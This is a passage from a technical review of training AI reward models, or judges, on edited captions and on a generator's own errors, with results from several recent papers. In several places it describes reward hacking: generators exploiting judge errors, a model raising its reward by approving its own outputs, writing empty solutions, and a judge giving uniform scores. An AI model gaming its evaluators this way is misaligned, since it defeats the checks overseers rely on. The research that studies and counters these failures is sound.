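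To measure the problem, Kamath and colleagues gave each of 56,191 images three captions: the original, a harmful edit and a harmless one. A model passed if it scored both correct captions above the wrong one. The usual test leaves out the harmless edit. Compared with that test, accuracy was 12.9% lower for ordinary CLIP and up to 38.7% lower for versions trained on edited negatives. Some drop is natural because the new test is stricter, but the drop for the tuned versions was up to three times as large as for ordinary CLIP.

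Kamath's group then trained CLIP on 591,753 harmless edits together with the harmful ones. The new model did better than ordinary CLIP on both tests and kept most of the gains from edited negatives. However, each kind of harmless edit, whether reordering phrases or replacing a word, helped only with captions changed in the same way. Developers therefore have to anticipate the harmless changes a generator might make as well as the harmful ones.

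## Training on the current generator's own errors

Developers can keep a judge up to date by collecting the current generator's mistakes, training the judge on them, and repeating this when the generator changes. They accept that the judge learns the kinds of errors a particular generator makes, whereas adding negative examples is meant to make the judge less dependent on the generator it learned from.

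### The retraining loop

One round works as follows:

1. Have the current generator write several outputs for each input, for example 16.
2. Label each output right or wrong, with an automatic check if one exists and with human annotators if not.
3. Pair a right output with a wrong one for the same input.
4. Train the judge to score the right one higher.
5. Use the judge to select outputs or train the generator, then go back to step 1 with the new generator.

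Versions of this loop date back to at least 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues collected new responses from their best current model, as *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) notes. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) includes V-STaR, which trains a judge on both right and wrong solutions sampled from a generator.

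Pairing outputs for the same input makes one shortcut useless. A judge that only predicts how hard the input is gives both outputs the same score. But the judge can still do well without comparing the output with its source. Suppose it can only recognise what kind of caption it is looking at, such as one that mentions a clock, and that a share c of the generator's captions of that kind are right. This kind then appears among the right examples in proportion to c and among the wrong ones in proportion to 1 − c. By the earlier formula for paired training, its best score is roughly

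log(c ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ β, plus a constant.

If the generator is right in 60% of captions that mention a clock and 95% of those that mention a dog, the log-odds of a correct caption are 0.4 and 2.9. The judge would score the dog captions higher without using the picture, and would still do so with a new generator that recognises clocks well.

For a date that the generator always gets right, c is 1 and the formula has no finite answer. Such inputs drop out of the data because a pair needs one right and one wrong output. With 16 outputs per input, an input that the generator gets wrong 5% of the time yields a pair in 56% of cases. An input that it gets wrong once in a thousand attempts yields a pair in only 1.6% of cases. The loop therefore gives the judge almost no training in how to score easy outputs.

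### Fewer invented objects, lower benchmark scores

Li and colleagues, who had trained caption judges on edited captions, also tried one round of this loop. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt from two versions of Qwen3-VL and labelled them automatically. For captions they used CHAIR, which checks the objects a caption mentions against those known to be in the picture. This gave 3,462 pairs, of which 30% (1,038) were captions and the rest were answers to questions. The judge was again a single scoring layer on a frozen model.

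The table shows the percentage of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture. The edit-trained judge is the 8-billion-parameter one.

| Prompts and generator | Default caption | Chosen by edit-trained judge | Chosen by own-error judge | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 2B | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 6.6% |
| First set, 8B | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 9.0% |
| Second set, 2B | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
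| Second set, 8B | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

On average, the own-error judge lowered the rate by 5.1 points compared with the default captions (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1), about a sixth of the reduction that perfect choices would achieve. Its training pairs came from the same pools of captions used in this test. In a cleaner test, the group left every pair from the second set of prompts out of training, and the judge still lowered the rate on that set by 4.1 points (1.1 to 6.9).

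CHAIR supplied both the labels and the final measure, so anything it misses affects both. A judge could also score well on CHAIR by preferring captions that mention fewer objects, and Li's group acknowledge that they haven't shown the chosen captions were as informative. On question answering, the judge trained on the generator's own errors chose no better than the one trained on edits.

On the public benchmark VL-RewardBench, the own-error judge had the lowest accuracy of the three, at 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the edit-trained judges with 2 and 8 billion parameters. On the hallucination part, it scored 68.8%, while a 2-billion-parameter judge trained on edits scored 76.9%. The own-error judge was the best at avoiding invented objects in Qwen's captions, but it was worse at spotting them in the benchmark's responses, which other models wrote. Its training pairs also covered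 few kinds of task, which probably explains part of the loss.

A judge may be able to learn from its generator's errors without losing general accuracy. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 2,400 own-error pairs, a judge trained from scratch scored 0.616 on the benchmark, while one that started from the edit-trained judge scored 0.690, slightly above its initial 0.680. At 2 billion parameters, judges from both starting points scored 0.615. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to 2,400 pairs being too few for the larger judge to reach its new optimum. If so, the larger edit-trained judge may have kept its general accuracy because it learned less from the new pairs, and they don't report how well it chose captions.

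The group repeated the experiment with generated images. Qwen-Image made 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked whether each image had the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Picking one of the 12 at random gave a passing image 76.5% of the time, and picking perfectly would give one 95.6% of the time. A judge trained on 3,000 own-error pairs did 5.4 points better than random choice (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3). CLIP, with no training on these errors, did 3.0 points better than random choice. The difference is about four images out of 160, far too few to show that the new judge is better than CLIP.

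Li's group also trained the 2-billion-parameter captioner on pairs of its own outputs. The share of its captions with invented objects fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with pairs labelled by the automatic checks, to 39.0% with pairs chosen by the edit-trained judge, and to 41.2% with pairs in random order. The correct labels from the checks were therefore no more useful than random ones for training the captioner, although they had helped the judge select captions.

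### Accuracy on fixed data and usefulness in training

If a judge can be better for one generator and worse in general, a benchmark ranking may not show which judge to deploy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report a similar mismatch in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where they used judges to train a generator to write stories. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Reddit votes and treated its preferences as the truth. They then trained smaller judges to predict its choices between human-written stories. "Answer-only" judges gave a verdict directly, while "thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first.

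The thinking judges were more accurate at every size. Each generator then wrote two stories per prompt and learned to prefer the one its judge picked. The reference model rated the generator trained with the answer-only judge higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. At their best points, the generators differed by an average of 126 Elo, which on the usual scale means the better one would win about 67% of pairwise comparisons.

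More accurate versions of the same judge weren't always more useful either. One thinking judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the earlier version produced a better generator.

These results depend heavily on the reference model, which was itself an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family and may simply share the other answer-only judges' biases. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only side in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side opened with the same line, a repetition that a reference comparing stories two at a time can't penalise. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that writing out the reasoning caused the difference.

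Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theoretical reason why accuracy can mislead. In a simplified generator that learns about each output separately, training on a judge's scores changes the logit of output y (the quantity that determines its probability) at the rate

G(y) × (f(y) − average score of the generator's current outputs).

An error therefore does little harm if the generator almost never writes the misjudged output, because G(y) is close to zero. It also does little harm if a bad output's score is wrong but still below average, since training will still make that output less likely. Some errors even help. A generator can settle on a mediocre output and take a very long time to find a better one. A judge that wrongly gives the mediocre output a low score prevents this.

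By this account, a judge that overrates dates is mostly harmless to a generator that hardly ever writes a date in the wrong place. This is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which a rare but overrated output came to dominate what the generator wrote, because that calculation gave the end point of training, while Shang's group prove their result for a limited amount of training. Their guarantee covers only outputs rarer than a certain threshold, which falls exponentially as training gets longer.

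The researchers used the theory to define a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every worse output scores below the judge's average score for the generator's own outputs. A judge's harm-aware accuracy can therefore vary between generators. The researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

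Giving more weight to test pairs that the generator was likely to write didn't consistently help. This is mild evidence against the idea that a judge only needs to be accurate on its own generator's outputs. It's mild because the test pairs came from an existing dataset, and reweighting other models' responses can't add errors those models never made. Li and colleagues recommend a more direct test of how well the judge picks the best of several samples from the generator it will be used with.

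### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Sampling from the generator is an inefficient way to find outputs that fool the judge if such outputs are rare. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the judge's own scores to guide the search, with a method called REFORM.

The method starts with a generator trained on the responses that annotators preferred. As the generator writes each token, the method picks one of the five most likely options that lowers the judge's score while keeping the text reasonably natural. The result should be a good response that the judge underrates. To find overrated responses, the method uses a generator trained to prefer bad responses and picks tokens that raise the score. In one case, a misspelled answer about stealing personal data scored 6.03, while the response that annotators had preferred scored 3.38.

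Pathmanathan and Huang made these variants for the 5% of training pairs that the judge already handled most confidently, then retrained it from scratch on the old and new pairs. On two datasets about helpful and harmless responses, its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% and from 68.75% to 67.01%. These drops amount to three and nine pairs out of 512, well within chance. The retrained judge lost less accuracy on average than the original when a language model made the responses wordier, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. It did slightly worse than the original when harmful words were in capitals.

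The method relies on each variant being as good or bad as its generator was trained to make it. Only GPT-4 and Gemini checked this, not people. Some of the printed "good" responses are full of misspellings and broken sentences, so the judge had some reason to score them low. Retraining on them may teach it to overlook bad writing. That could be acceptable in a judge of harmfulness, but a translation judge is supposed to notice poor fluency.

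The search also considers only the generator's five most likely continuations at each step. For a translation engine, these would rarely include a date in place of an ordinary sentence, so the method would probably miss the fault that Kocyigit and colleagues found. Allowing ten or more tokens at each step uncovered more overrated responses, but they were less readable.

### Training the judge and generator together

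When developers retrain a judge in rounds, it can become outdated within each round as the generator changes. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compared a frozen judge with one that was trained alongside its generator. As the generator changed, the frozen judge's error rate rose, while the updated judge's fell. The generator trained with the updated judge also did better on all five benchmarks.

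*V₁* (2026) describes a single model that writes several solutions to a programming problem, then compares them in pairs and scores each one. Running the solutions against test cases shows which are correct, and those results train the model both to write and to judge. In a control experiment, the model learned to judge from solutions its original version had written before this training. It did worse on all three coding benchmarks than the model that learned from its current solutions. This is fairly direct evidence that a model's current outputs are better than its old ones for training it to judge, since both versions were trained to write and judge and chose their final answers the same way.

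Training the judge and the model together created two new problems. The judge could give every solution a score of 0.5, which was never very wrong but didn't distinguish good solutions from bad ones. The researchers stopped this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the correct score. The model could also write empty solutions because they were easy for the judge to correctly mark as wrong. To prevent this, the researchers trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

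A more basic problem arises when the same model writes and judges the responses, and its approval is the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that the model can then raise its reward either by writing better responses or by approving more of the ones it already writes, and ordinary training does not favor the first. In its experiment, a model trained this way lost about 19 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, over 400 steps and ended well below where it started. The paper also argues that the responses a model writes most easily may be the ones it judges most overconfidently. This resembles the problem with easy outputs, but here the same model's habits affect both the writing and the scores.

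Real test cases protect *V₁* from this, because approving a wrong solution earns no reward. A separate judge also removes the most direct way to inflate scores, but it can share the generator's blind spots if both come from the same base model. In any version of the loop, the generator's outputs become the judge's next training data, so *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) models the two as players in a game in which the generator's choices affect what the judge learns.

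### Keeping old data and mixing generators

After several rounds, developers have labelled outputs from several versions of the generator. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared three ways of using them. They trained the judge on the latest round's data, on the data from all rounds so far, or on a sample from all those rounds that was the same size as one round. They ran four rounds with a small language model and, in each round, labelled responses to 1,000 instructions using a much larger reward model in place of human annotators.

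All three methods were much better than stopping after one round. With a single round, the generator's true quality collapsed once training had moved it far from its starting point, even though the judge had learned from the same generator's earlier outputs. Keeping all the data gave the best results. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the generator still exploited the judge's errors somewhat after the fourth.

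The same-size sample is the fairest test of mixing, and it did only slightly better than the latest data alone. Most of the benefit of keeping all the data therefore seems to come from its quantity, not from the variety of generators. That variety was also limited, because each generator was a version of the same model, restarted from the same point each round.

Other evidence on mixing generators in the training data conflicts. BLEURT-QE, trained on translations from many engines, rejected most shuffled translations, but it also differed from single-engine judges in size and amount of data. In early work by Dušek and colleagues, adding ratings of other programs made the judge worse at grading a new program. A clearer test would train judges on the same number of labels from one, three and ten unrelated generators, then test them all on an unseen generator.

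In theory, training a judge on a mixture of outputs from several translation engines can teach it about errors that only some of the engines make. But if all the engines translate dates correctly, the mixture can't teach the judge how to score a date paired with an unrelated sentence.

### What the loop costs

Labelling is the main expense where no automatic check exists. Test cases can label code, and known answers can label mathematics, but translations usually need human raters. Repeating MLQE's procedure for a new engine would take at least 21,000 ratings per language pair for the training set alone. A smaller update may be enough, since Dušek's group got a useful judge from 200 ratings of a new program. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids new labels by correcting the judge for the change in the generator. Such methods typically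 give more weight to old examples that the new generator is more likely to write, so they can't help with errors missing from the old data.

Training a small judge takes little computing. Li's group tried 540 training settings for their scoring layer in about nine minutes on one graphics processor, once they had stored the frozen model's internal vectors. Most of their computing went into sampling outputs and running the frozen model. Retraining the judge on all the data collected so far takes more computing each round. If every round adds the same amount of data, four rounds take 2.5 times as much judge training as using only the latest data.

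Using only new data takes less training but can make a judge less accurate on the data it handled before. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned their finished judge on the discovered failures alone, its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. A penalty for changing the model's internal vectors raised this only to 52.32%. The loss isn't always so severe. The judges that Singh and colleagues retrained on newer generators mostly kept their accuracy on older ones. The discovered failures were an extreme training set, because every example came from a search for outputs that the old judge would get wrong.

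The loop also doesn't directly train the judge to reject outputs unrelated to their inputs, since every output is the generator's attempt at its own input. Developers who want that protection have to keep random negatives in the training data. A very small share may be enough, as it was for MetricX-24, but nobody seems to have tested whether that still works after several rounds of retraining on a generator's own errors.
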